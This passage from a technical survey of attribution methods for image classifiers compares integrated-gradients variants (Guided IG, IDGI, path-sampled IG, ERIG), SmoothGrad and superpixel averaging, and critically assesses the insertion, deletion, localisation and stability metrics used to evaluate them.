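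Second, the gradients at different steps are correlated. In a photograph of a house finch, gradients taken at three points of the path resembled those at many other steps. By the earlier formula for the variance of a mean, averaging 200 gradients with an average correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative value) reduces the standard deviation to 32% of a single gradient's, compared with 7% if the steps were independent. Irrelevant pixels whose gradients keep the same sign along the path accumulate attribution instead of averaging out.

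Correlation alone doesn't prove that the accumulated attribution is an error, because a pixel that the network uses throughout the path also has similar gradients at every step.

Guided IG changes the path to avoid steep directions. It works as follows.

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient at the current picture.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
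3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, so that the total remaining distance shrinks by a fixed amount.
4. Add gradient times movement to the attribution of each moved pixel.
5. Repeat from the new picture until every pixel has its final value.

Completeness still holds, but the path can stray far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also tested versions that make the path pass through anchors, which are points on that line. With 20 anchors, the procedure runs separately on each of the 21 segments.

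On ImageNet, Guided IG raised the agreement with human-marked pixels from 0.655 to 0.712 for the Inception network. On retina photographs, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and a simple edge detector (0.643), but with 20 anchors it reached 0.863. In the later comparison by Kim and colleagues, which used a score that doesn't rely on human markings, Guided IG beat IG on all three ImageNet networks but lost to it in three of the six network-dataset pairs for pets and flowers.

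Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human annotations. They followed closed paths that start at a photograph, pass through two random points and return to it. Reversing such a path gives each pixel the opposite attribution, so the average over all closed paths is zero, and they treated any non-zero value as error. Over 10,000 paths, IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG. But Guided IG changes pixels when their gradients are small, which tends to make its attributions small, and this would lower the squared error even if it ranked the pixels no better.

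### IDGI

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step distributes credit. They split the movement from one picture to the next into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Over a small step, only the part along the gradient changes the score, so they treat the other part as noise. The algorithm has three operations per step:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current picture.
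2. Compute d, the actual change in the score between this picture and the next.
3. Add gᵢ² × d / (g·g) to the attribution of each pixel i, where g·g is the sum of all squared gradients.

If two pixels have gradient g = (3, 4) and move by (0.2, −0.1), IG gives them 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4, which add up to d = 0.2. IDGI gives them 9 × 0.2/25 = 0.072 and 16 × 0.2/25 = 0.128. The sum is the same, but the second pixel, whose movement lowered the score, now gets the larger positive attribution. Treating movement perpendicular to the gradient as noise is therefore a strong assumption, because its contributions cancel in the total but can be real effects for individual pixels.

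IDGI's formula doesn't include the amount by which a pixel moves. IDGI can therefore credit a black pixel from a black baseline, which IG can't do, but it can also credit a pixel that is empty. For the score x₁ + x₂ and the image (1, 0), IDGI with a black baseline gives (0.5, 0.5). This is the leakage that Shah and colleagues found in gradient maps.

Yang and colleagues report that IDGI improved IG, Guided IG and a method based on gradual blurring across 11 classifiers. However, IDGI loses linearity, the property that the map of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps. Completeness holds exactly for any number of steps, because the shares in each step add up to d. Users therefore can no longer detect that they have used too few steps by checking the sum of the attributions.

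### Path-sampled IG

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, April 2026) proposes averaging over baselines that lie on the straight path. The method picks a random position s between 0 and 1, starts IG from the image at that position, and averages the resulting maps over all s.

The average reduces to one integral. Write gᵢ(t) for the gradient of pixel i at position t. IG from position s counts the gradients between s and 1, so it gives

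(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ₛ¹ gᵢ(t) dt.

The gradient at t counts only if s is smaller than t. With uniform sampling this has probability t, and therefore

PS-IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ t × gᵢ(t) dt.

Each gradient is weighted by its position on the path, and the computation takes no longer than ordinary IG.

Kamalov and colleagues model the gradient as a smooth signal plus noise that is independent at every position. The variance of a weighted integral is then proportional to the integral of the squared weight, which is 1 for IG and ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 for path-sampled IG. They describe the path-sampled map as more stable.

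But the weights also shrink the signal. If the signal is constant along the path, it falls to ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. The noise's standard deviation falls to √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5/0.58 ≈ 0.87 times IG's. Halving every IG attribution would cut the variance further, to one quarter, without changing the heatmap.

If the signal varies along the path but never changes sign, path-sampled IG's ratio relative to IG is √3 times the signal's average position on the path. Path-sampled IG is therefore better only when that position is beyond 1/√3, or about 0.58. The measurements by Miglani and colleagues suggest an earlier position, since most of the rise came early. If the signal were spread evenly over the first third of the path, its average position would be 1/6 and the ratio would be only 0.29, because path-sampled IG gives the most weight to the saturated end.

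Completeness also changes, in that the attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score along the path, instead of minus the baseline's score. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 10 over the first third of the path and then stays at 10. The average along the path is 8.33, so the map accounts for only 1.67 of the 10 points.

Kamalov and colleagues tested the variance claim by adding independent noise to three functions of three variables. The variance fell to about one third each time, which confirms the arithmetic. The test is weak evidence about image classifiers, where Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different steps are correlated.

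### Spectral, Fisher–Rao and self-guided paths

Spectral IG, the method in the table of baselines, uses a singular value decomposition in each colour channel to split the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns, ranked by strength. The path fades in the strong patterns first. In photographs these are mostly large shapes, while the weak ones hold fine texture and noise. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the fading periods overlap, and at 1 the path is the straight line of IG. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, the score was 0.342 at a setting of 0.5 and 0.230 at 0.6, so a small change in the setting can remove the benefit.

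*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability. Taking the square root of each probability places every possible prediction on a sphere, where the shortest route between two predictions in Fisher–Rao geometry is an arc of a great circle. The algorithm starts at the photograph and changes it in small steps so that the network's prediction roughly follows this arc. It may stop before the probabilities are equal, and completeness is then relative to the image it reached.

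With FRInGe, users no longer choose a baseline image, but they do choose limits on the step size and two terms that keep the changes smooth across neighbouring pixels. Results generally got worse when Martino and Tschiatschek removed the smoothing. FRInGe had a better average than all ten other methods on five of six networks in a test of whether the size of attributions matches changes in confidence as pixels are restored. It did not score best on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, and it was more stable than IG under small changes to the image on only two of the six networks.

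*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, by Henry, Ruget and colleagues, also starts its path at the photograph. At each step the algorithm makes two versions of the picture, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the network's confidence in them. It then moves the picture in the direction that lowers the confidence, and stops when the confidence falls below 1%. It scales the gradients at each step to add up to the drop in confidence, so completeness again holds by construction.

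Gradients from the saturated part of this path also carried some information. Henry and colleagues revealed the pixels of a ladybird picture in order of attribution and measured how fast the network's confidence returned. The area under the curve was 0.92 for gradients from the steep part, 0.69 for those from the saturated part and 0.42 for a random order. However, people can still recognise the picture at the end of the path, so the map describes how the network loses confidence under carefully chosen noise, not how its confidence differs between a photograph with the object and one without it.

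### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

Most of these methods produce maps with fewer specks outside the object, which people tend to take as progress even though a network can rely on pixels there. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this by altering handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner gave away the class. They trained a network on these images that was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A blurred edge detector drew a neat outline of the digit, while expected gradients marked the corner.

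A second dataset had noise scattered across each picture, and the intensity of the noise encoded the class. The map for a network that classified these pictures accurately looked just like the map for an untrained one. A clean map would be wrong for a classifier that uses scattered pixels.

Removal tests are better evidence than how a map looks, but they can favour a method that resembles the test. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Martino and Tschiatschek found that a path of gradually blurred images scored best on insertion and deletion tests, and they suspect that using blur in those tests helped it.

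Kim and colleagues have the broadest evidence for a cleaner path. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their ordering doesn't guarantee faithful attributions, so they rely on several kinds of test. On one that fills in removed pixels in a way that hides the shape of the gap, spectral IG scored 0.267 for a ResNet18, compared with 0.151 for IG. Its maps also overlapped more with objects, and networks retrained on CIFAR-10 pictures lost more accuracy when the pixels it highlighted were removed than when those highlighted by IG were. These results make it likely that spectral IG ranks pixels better than IG with a black baseline, but they don't settle whether it would also beat IG with a well-chosen baseline.

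Retraining can mislead too, because the new network may learn different features from the original. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that if two features carry the same information, the new network may perform just as well without the one the original network used, which would make an accurate map look bad.

Cui and Fan reject both removal tests and agreement with human markings, because removal breaks up the relationships between pixels and comparison with human markings is valid only if the network sees as people do. They propose judging a map by its attribution error, which is how far it departs from completeness, but this measure can't show which path is better. For a function that returns the larger of two pixel values, the attributions (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) both have an error of zero, and IDGI has zero error even with a single step. Choosing between such maps requires a network whose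 use of the pixels is known in advance, like the one that used the corner to identify the class.

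## Which features survive averaging along a path

IG adds up a pixel's contributions over the steps of its path, and these contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose a path has four steps. A pixel on the object contributes +1 at each step, and a background pixel contributes +2, −2, +2 and −2. The totals are 4 and 0, so the map shows the object pixel and leaves the background pixel blank. Adding the magnitudes instead gives 4 and 8, which ranks the background pixel higher.

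This effect, called sign cancellation, depends on the attribution method as well as on the network. IDGI divides each change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. If both pixels in the example brighten by the same amount at every step, IDGI gives the object pixel 0.8 and the background pixel 3.2, while IG gives them 4 and 0. Both methods satisfy completeness here, since each pair of values adds up to the total change of 4.

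Squaring removes the sign of a pixel's gradient, so IDGI's contributions cancel only where the output falls. Yang and colleagues point out that nothing cancels if the output rises at every step. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) proposes another rule, which counts a point on the path only if the pixel's gradient there is smaller than at the image itself and has the same sign. With the sign condition alone, the background pixel's two negative contributions would remain and total −4, the same size as the object pixel's 4.

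Contributions from different pixels can also cancel at a single step. This happens on the saturated part of a path, which was the last 70% in one of Kapishnikov and colleagues' examples. This separate effect doesn't reduce any single pixel's total.

### Entropy-regularised IG

The most direct evidence on what the sign does comes from a November study by Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, also divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. Pixel i, with gradient gᵢ, gets the share

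wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

This softmax formula spreads the shares as evenly as possible while keeping the share-weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen threshold. A higher temperature τ makes the shares more even. For two pixels with gradients of 3 and 4, the shares are 0.09 and 0.91 at τ = 3, and 0.48 and 0.52 at τ = 100. IDGI's shares for the same pixels are 0.36 and 0.64.

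Unlike IDGI, ERIG depends on the units of the gradient. If the gradients are 0.03 and 0.04, IDGI's shares don't change, but ERIG's shares at τ = 3 become 0.4999 and 0.5001.

Myana and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. Let L_f be the fastest rate at which the output can change, L_g the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, P the length of the path and η the change in the image. Leaving out terms that vanish for small η,

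‖change in map‖ ≤ (L_f + ½ L_g P) × ‖η‖ × (1 + R),

R = L_f² L_g P / (2τ × (L_f + ½ L_g P)).

The part of the bound without R covers changes in the output along the path, and R covers changes in the shares. A softmax changes by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in its inputs, so doubling τ halves R. But when τ is very high, every pixel gets the same share, and R approaches zero because the map no longer distinguishes the pixels. The bound therefore can't be used to choose the best τ, and nobody can compute L_f and L_g for an ordinary deep network. Myana and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3.

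ERIG was compared with five other methods on six ImageNet networks, three of them vision transformers. The path methods all used a black baseline and 200 steps. ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was only 0.44% on insertion, deletion and a related test that restores pixels to a blurred image. Its reported gains in stability and in overlap with objects were much larger.

### How much of the stability gain is scale

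For each of 100 images, Myana and colleagues added 50 random noise patterns and recorded the largest change in the map. This measure, raw max-sensitivity, depends on the size of the attributions. They also report a version of relative input stability that divides the change in the map by the map's length and the change in the image by the image's length. The table shows how many times lower ERIG's score was than the next-best method's.

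| Network | Advantage in max-sensitivity | Advantage in relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 116 | 12 |
| EfficientNet | 60 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 51 | 4.5 |
| ViT-Base | 31 | 1.4 |
| EVA-02 | 79 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3 | 200 | 13 |

Adjusting for scale removes most of ERIG's advantage. On a ViT-B fine-tuned to recognise pet breeds, it had the best max-sensitivity of the six methods but the worst relative input stability, at 26.0 compared with 10.2 for IG. It did better against deliberately chosen changes to ImageNet pictures, where its scale-adjusted score was 3.6 to 63 times lower than the better of IG and IDGI, the only other methods tested.

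Even the scale-adjusted measure can understate how much a map has changed, because it doesn't correct for a constant added to every pixel. For example, a two-pixel map that goes from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) changes by 1% relative to its length. After the usual rescaling for display, the same map reverses completely, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

ERIG's maps may be nearly constant, with a faint pattern on top. Its attributions have the same total as IG's, but the published scores for ResNet101 imply that ERIG's map, treated as a vector, is about 280 times shorter than IG's. If the pixel values are standardised in the usual way, its length is about 0.0014. A constant map is the shortest one with a given total, so a map of this length on a 224 by 224 colour image can have a total of at most 0.54. The attributions add up to the rise in class probability between the black image and the photograph,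 which is probably about that much or more, so the map would have to be nearly constant.

This is a rough estimate from averages. It also fits poorly with another of Myana and colleagues' results, that ERIG's shares become about as concentrated as IDGI's where the output changes quickly. Checking the raw maps would settle the question. If they are nearly constant, much of the remaining stability advantage comes from the constant rather than the pattern people see.

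The study's new measure of noise in a map shares max-sensitivity's weakness of depending on the scale of the attributions. It is the negative logarithm of an estimated noise variance, so dividing every attribution by 100 raises the score by 4 points without changing the heatmap. On ResNet101, ERIG scored 16.8, IDGI 9.4 and IG 6.6. With ERIG excluded, the noise measure correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with the two scale-dependent stability measures but at only about 0.2 with the scale-adjusted one.

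### Putting the sign back

In an appendix, Myana and colleagues multiply each share by the sign of the pixel's gradient (+1 or −1) and change nothing else. Contributions can then cancel along the path even where the output keeps rising. The signed shares no longer sum to 1, so this variant does not satisfy completeness.

Object overlap in the table is the area marked by both the map and a hand-drawn object mask, divided by the area marked by either. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map classifies correctly as object or background. Both are averages over 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95, applied after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

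| ResNet101 | ERIG | Signed ERIG | IDGI | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.311 | 0.492 | 0.395 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.327 | 0.700 | 0.321 | 0.388 |
| Object overlap (higher is better) | 0.162 | 0.251 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| Pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.524 | 0.632 | 0.640 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 1.1 | 41.6 | 18.7 | 30.3 |

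Restoring the sign raised the overlap by more than half, but it made the insertion and deletion scores much worse and the map less stable. These changes went in the same direction on all six networks. Part of the loss of stability occurs because a gradient close to zero can change sign after a tiny change to the image, and the pixel's contribution then jumps from positive to negative.

Myana and colleagues think that evidence from the object keeps its direction along the path, while the influence of background and texture varies. If so, averaging would cancel mostly background. Insertion and deletion scores would get worse because the network still responds to some of the pixels whose attributions cancelled.

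This is an inference from the scores. The figure illustrating it is a schematic with hypothetical weights, and the study contains no count of gradient signs inside and outside the objects. Several of its numbers are also consistent with another explanation.

IDGI's masks on ResNet101 are almost empty and have a pixel accuracy of 0.632, so background must make up about 63% of the average picture. Marking an object pixel raises accuracy above that level, and marking a background pixel lowers it. Signed ERIG has an accuracy of 0.524, so it marked more background than object pixels, averaged over the thresholds. Unsigned ERIG, at 0.658, marked more object than background pixels. The same holds for the other five networks.

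The gain in overlap may come largely from marking more of the image. A mask covering the entire image would have an overlap of about 0.37 on ResNet101, higher than any method in the study. If the rescaling keeps negative values below positive ones, zero in a signed map usually falls somewhere in the middle of the range, so the lower thresholds mark nearly the whole image.

Cancellation may not be the only cause of the fall in fidelity. IG also keeps the sign, yet it had a better deletion score than signed ERIG on all six networks and a better insertion score on four. If ERIG's shares are nearly equal, as its short maps suggest, multiplying them by +1 or −1 gives roughly a count of signs, so a pixel with a tiny gradient counts almost as much as one with a large gradient. Such a map would rank pixels poorly even if no important pixel's values cancelled out.

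A direct test of the reading would be simple. For each pixel, let cᵢₖ be its IG contribution at step k and compute

consistency = |Σₖ cᵢₖ| / Σₖ |cᵢₖ|.

In the opening example, the object pixel scores 1 and the background pixel 0. If a pixel's 200 contributions were equal in size and had independent random signs, its score would average about 0.06. Neighbouring steps on a real path are correlated, so chance alone would give a higher figure. Myana and colleagues had the gradients and object masks needed to compare average scores inside and outside the objects, which would show whether object evidence is more consistent.

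### Good deletion scores with almost no object overlap

IDGI had the best deletion score on ResNet101 but the lowest object overlap. The contrast was sharper on DeiT3, where it had the best insertion score of any method (0.734) and an overlap of 0.007. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that IDGI ranks pixels well by their effect on the network's output but almost completely misses the object.

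The deletion and overlap measures can disagree because deletion uses only the order of the pixels, while overlap uses their values after rescaling. IDGI's maps contain a few isolated, extremely high values. Rescaling sets the highest to 1, which pushes most other pixels below 0.05, the lowest threshold. Those pixels count as unmarked even if they are in the right order and lie on the object.

IDGI does better on measures that don't depend on fixed thresholds. Yang and colleagues calculated how well the ranking of pixels separates those inside a human-drawn box from those outside, where 0.5 is chance. On ResNet101V2, a revised version of the network, IG scored 0.709 and IG with IDGI 0.811. When they chose the best threshold for each image, IDGI also had the higher F1 score, which accounts for both missed pixels and false alarms. A replication, *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), confirmed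 most of IDGI's gains for MobileNetV2 and the ResNets, with exceptions for some of the methods it was combined with. It also found IDGI more sensitive to the number of steps.

The near-zero overlap therefore comes mostly from how Myana and colleagues turned maps into masks. Localisation and fidelity can also genuinely conflict, because a network may use what surrounds the object, as in the earlier example of cars and roads. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a classifier does this, a map concentrated on the tumour would score well on localisation but be wrong about what the classifier used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for this reason and treats neither as a substitute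 for the other.

### The measures disagree with one another

Insertion and deletion measures do not need human annotations, but they are not a reliable standard. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested how consistently such measures rank methods. They used one small network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector.

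When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input and SHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, did best. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the order reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network, did best, and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector uses no information about the network, so its success reflects a fault in the test. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network uses.

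Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first is closely related to insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that it produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, provided that both replace missing pixels in the same way. Tomsett and colleagues removed at most 100 of 1,024 pixels, so their test covers the end of an insertion curve. The reversal they found is in effect a conflict between deletion and that part of insertion.

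Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods the same way from one image to the next. On their scale, 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Averages over the 10,000 images were still precise, so a measure can rank methods consistently on average but be a poor guide to which map is best for a particular photograph. They present these findings as an illustration from one network, not a general result.

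Later work on larger networks supports this. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They proved that this happens even for a linear score. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting A to zero changes the score by 0.3 and setting B to zero changes it by 0.9, so B should rank first, as it does with gradient times input and IG. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A should rank first, as it does in the gradient map.

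Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this is because insertion favours methods that quickly make the picture look normal again. Picard and colleagues found that it does so because 80% of its score comes from pictures far from anything in the training data. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one.

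*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared measures across normal and adversarially trained networks. Localisation barely correlated with insertion and deletion scores (−0.09 to 0.18). Insertion and deletion scores correlated with each other at 0.86, but lower is better for deletion, so a map that did better on one usually did worse on the other. Both scores mainly followed the network's confidence.

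Given this, ERIG's average lead of 0.44% on the fidelity tests is too small to be meaningful. The drop after restoring the sign is more credible because it is large, it appears in all three fidelity tests on all six networks, and each comparison uses the same network for both maps.

Even with a perfect measure, there might be no single correct ranking of pixels. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be best for every number of pixels only if the best set of n pixels is always contained in the best set of n + 1. This condition would fail if, for example, a network recognised a dog best from the snout when shown one feature, but from the two ears when shown two.

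### Pixels that cancel but still matter

A pixel with a large IG attribution had a net influence on the output along this path. If its consistency is also close to 1, that influence had the same direction along nearly all of the path. A large attribution alone could also come from a single large step or from a small imbalance between large positive and negative contributions.

A pixel that cancels may still be one that the network uses. Take a score that depends on one pixel through

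f(x) = 4x(1 − x),

which is 0 for black, 1 for mid-grey and 0 again for white. On the path from black to white, the derivative falls from 4 to −4, and IG gives the pixel exactly zero. That is a correct comparison of the two endpoints. Yet darkening the white pixel from 1 to 0.9 raises the score from 0 to 0.36, so the network is highly sensitive to it at the image being explained.

Changing the baseline can change the result. On the path from mid-grey to white, the derivative is negative throughout and the pixel gets an attribution of −1. The same pixel's influence cancels along another path, so its consistency depends on both the path and the pixel.

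Software that computes integrated gradients (IG) already has the contributions from each step along the path, so it can report the sum of their magnitudes alongside the ordinary total. If a region has a large sum of magnitudes but a total near zero, it is worth changing that region slightly in the photograph and measuring the score.

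## Averaging over noisy copies of the image and over groups of pixels

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while superpixel methods average a single map over groups of neighbouring pixels. Both make maps look cleaner, but SmoothGrad discards the variation in gradients between noisy copies, and superpixel averaging discards the differences between pixels within a group.

### What SmoothGrad blurs

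With many noisy copies, as described earlier, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of a blurred score, the network's mean score over noisy versions of the image. The blur flattens ripples in the score. If part of the score varies with a pixel's value x as sin(ωx), noise with standard deviation σ multiplies that part by exp(−ω²σ²/2). Take

S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) + 0.1 sin(20x).

The derivative is 1 + cos(1000x) + 2 cos(20x). With σ = 0.15, SmoothGrad returns about 1 + 0.02 cos(20x). Losing the fast ripple hardly matters, because it never moves the score by more than 0.002. But SmoothGrad also removes almost all of the slow ripple, which can move the score by 0.2 when x changes by only 0.16. With σ = 0.05, about 61% of the slow ripple would remain.

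These ripples appear in the score as a pixel's value changes, not in the map from one pixel to the next. A linear network with checkerboard weights has a checkerboard map at every noise level. SmoothGrad therefore may not remove the grid patterns that strided layers cause.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes such smoothing as a low-pass filter, which makes maps clearer but may make them less faithful to the original model. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) adds that, for a variant that averages squared gradients, each noise level σ brings out a different band of frequencies. Taking the derivative strengthens high frequencies and blurring weakens them, so intermediate frequencies dominate. Two maps made with different values of σ can therefore disagree even if each is correct for its own σ.

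Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the specks in gradient maps might accurately mark scattered pixels that are central to a network's decision. When they looked through 200 images, they also noticed that SmoothGrad helped most when the object had a uniform background. They weren't sure why, but suggested that noise may affect some textures more than others.

### Stability and distance from the plain gradient

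Ye and Farnia (2024) studied how SmoothGrad's noise level affects stability when the training data change. Their paper, *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, appeared at a conference in 2025 under the title *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*.

They considered two training sets that differ in one image and proved upper limits on how much this difference can be expected to change the map. If U is the limit for the gradient map, the limit for SmoothGrad is

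U × (A/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)).

Here A depends on the network's weights, β on the curvature of the training loss, and c on the learning rate. U is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training images. If βc = 1, doubling the noise lowers SmoothGrad's limit by 29%. Ye and Farnia could not prove a better limit for IG than for the gradient map, because IG also multiplies by the pixel difference.

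An upper limit doesn't show how stable actual maps are. When σ is smaller than A, SmoothGrad's limit is also higher than the gradient map's. More noise also shrinks the whole map. The theorem assumes that the network's inputs, and therefore its scores, stay within a fixed range. If no score exceeds M in absolute value, the SmoothGrad map's length is at most M/σ, and doubling the noise halves this limit. Smaller maps differ by smaller amounts even if their patterns are no more alike.

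Ye and Farnia's ImageNet experiment is better evidence because it also compares which pixels rank highest, which doesn't depend on the maps' scale. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 images and compared the two networks' maps for 512 test images. They set the noise to 15% of the pixel range and averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image. The top-500 overlap is calculated like the top-100 overlap in the April benchmark, but with 500 pixels.

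| Method | Structural similarity, plain | With noise averaging | Top-500 overlap, plain | With noise averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

For the gradient map, smoothing raised the number of shared pixels among the top 500 from about 57 to about 109, while chance would give about 5. Nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed. Smoothing also raised the overlap for every pair of different architectures. Structural similarity didn't always rise, and for IG on two newer networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, it fell from 0.268 to 0.242.

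The tradeoff is that averaging over noisy copies moves the map away from the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia call this distance the fidelity error. They proved that it is at most proportional to the noise level σ, and it grew steadily with σ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the plain gradient is not the ground truth for which pixels matter, so a map can move away from it and become better at predicting the effect of removing pixels.

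SmoothGrad seems to improve on the plain gradient map. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on 200 ImageNet images, SmoothGrad improved the deletion score from 14.0% to 11.1% and the insertion score from 54.2% to 60.3%. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that it also beat the gradient map on a deletion-type test for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. One likely reason is that removing a pixel is a large change, and a slope averaged over a wide neighbourhood may predict its effect better than the slope at a single point.

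### Noisy copies and natural images

The noisy copies may be unlike any image in the network's training data. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) compared a ResNet50's internal responses to different kinds of altered photographs and found that its responses to noisy copies did not closely match those to natural images. When they trained the network further on pictures with added noise and altered brightness, its SmoothGrad maps became visibly worse. They think the network had learned to ignore the noise.

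Smilkov and colleagues had found the opposite. In their experiments, training with noise made the maps sharper, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Both groups judged the maps by eye, and Luo and colleagues changed noise and brightness together, so it is unclear which result is more general.

Instead of adding noise, Luo and colleagues blacken about 70% of the pixels at random in each copy. They evaluated the resulting maps by the mutual information between photograph and map, which measures how much information the map contains about the photograph. But a plain copy of the photograph would score highest on this measure, although it contains no information about the network, so the test can't show that their maps are more faithful than SmoothGrad's.

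The mismatch also varies across the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15. Noise pushes a black pixel below 0 in half of the copies, but it pushes a mid-grey pixel out of range in only about 0.1% of them. If all brightness levels are equally common, about 12% of pixel values fall outside the range. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdaptGrad, which adapts the noise instead of using a level set by hand.

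Users can check a SmoothGrad map by running the classifier on the noisy copies of the image. If the class score drops sharply, the map mostly reflects how the network behaves on images it can't recognise.

### Superpixel gradients

A superpixel is a small segment of similar pixels that a segmentation program finds in the photograph without using the network. Gong and colleagues replace each pixel's derivative with the average over its superpixel.

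They measure the error of a map against the map of an ideal network trained on unlimited data. Let eᵢ be the difference between the two gradients at pixel i, and ē the mean difference in a group of n pixels. Then

Σᵢ eᵢ² = n ē² + Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)².

Averaging replaces every eᵢ with ē, so only n ē² remains. The part that disappears, Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)², is n times the variance of the errors within the group. Summing over all groups G gives

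squared error removed = Σ_G (size of G) × (variance of e within G).

For example, four errors of 3, −1, 2 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.5. Averaging lowers the total squared error from 14 to 4, a reduction of 10, which matches the formula (4 × 2.5 = 10).

The result is never negative, so grouping seems unable to do harm. However, the formula compares the averaged map with an averaged version of the ideal map, so any real differences within a group don't count. If t is the ideal gradient and the comparison is with the original ideal map, averaging also adds the variance of t:

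net squared error removed = Σ_G (size of G) × (variance of e − variance of t).

Averaging over a group of pixels therefore helps only where the errors vary more within the group than the true gradient does. This is probably true of a patch of sky, but may not be true of a segment that contains both a dog's eye and the fur around it.

Gong and colleagues tested stability on two datasets. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks on separate sets of images and divided each test picture into 100 superpixels of about ten pixels each, using SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made EfficientNet-B0 networks and Quickshift, which groups pixels around local peaks in the density of colours and positions. Pixel-level maps from different networks had low structural similarity for almost all methods, and using superpixels raised it substantially.

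They also compared superpixels with the same number of square patches or random groups of pixels. The results below are for the gradient map on ImageNet.

| Averaging | Deletion, % (lower is better) | Insertion, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 54.2 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 |
| Square patches | 21.4 | 58.0 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 |

Superpixels did far better than random groups, which suggests that similar neighbouring pixels tend to have similar importance. For IG, superpixels improved insertion from 60.5% to 64.4% but worsened deletion from 11.3% to 13.4%. Gains in insertion are harder to interpret, because square patches also improved insertion while making deletion much worse. Insertion scores may rise just because whole patches are restored at once.

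Gong and colleagues recommend dividing each ImageNet picture into 1,000 to 2,000 groups of roughly 25 to 50 pixels. Much larger groups made the attributions less similar between networks and less correlated with the effect of masking random regions.

### How XRAI ranks segments

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) also combines attributions over regions, but it chooses among overlapping segments of different sizes. The algorithm works as follows.

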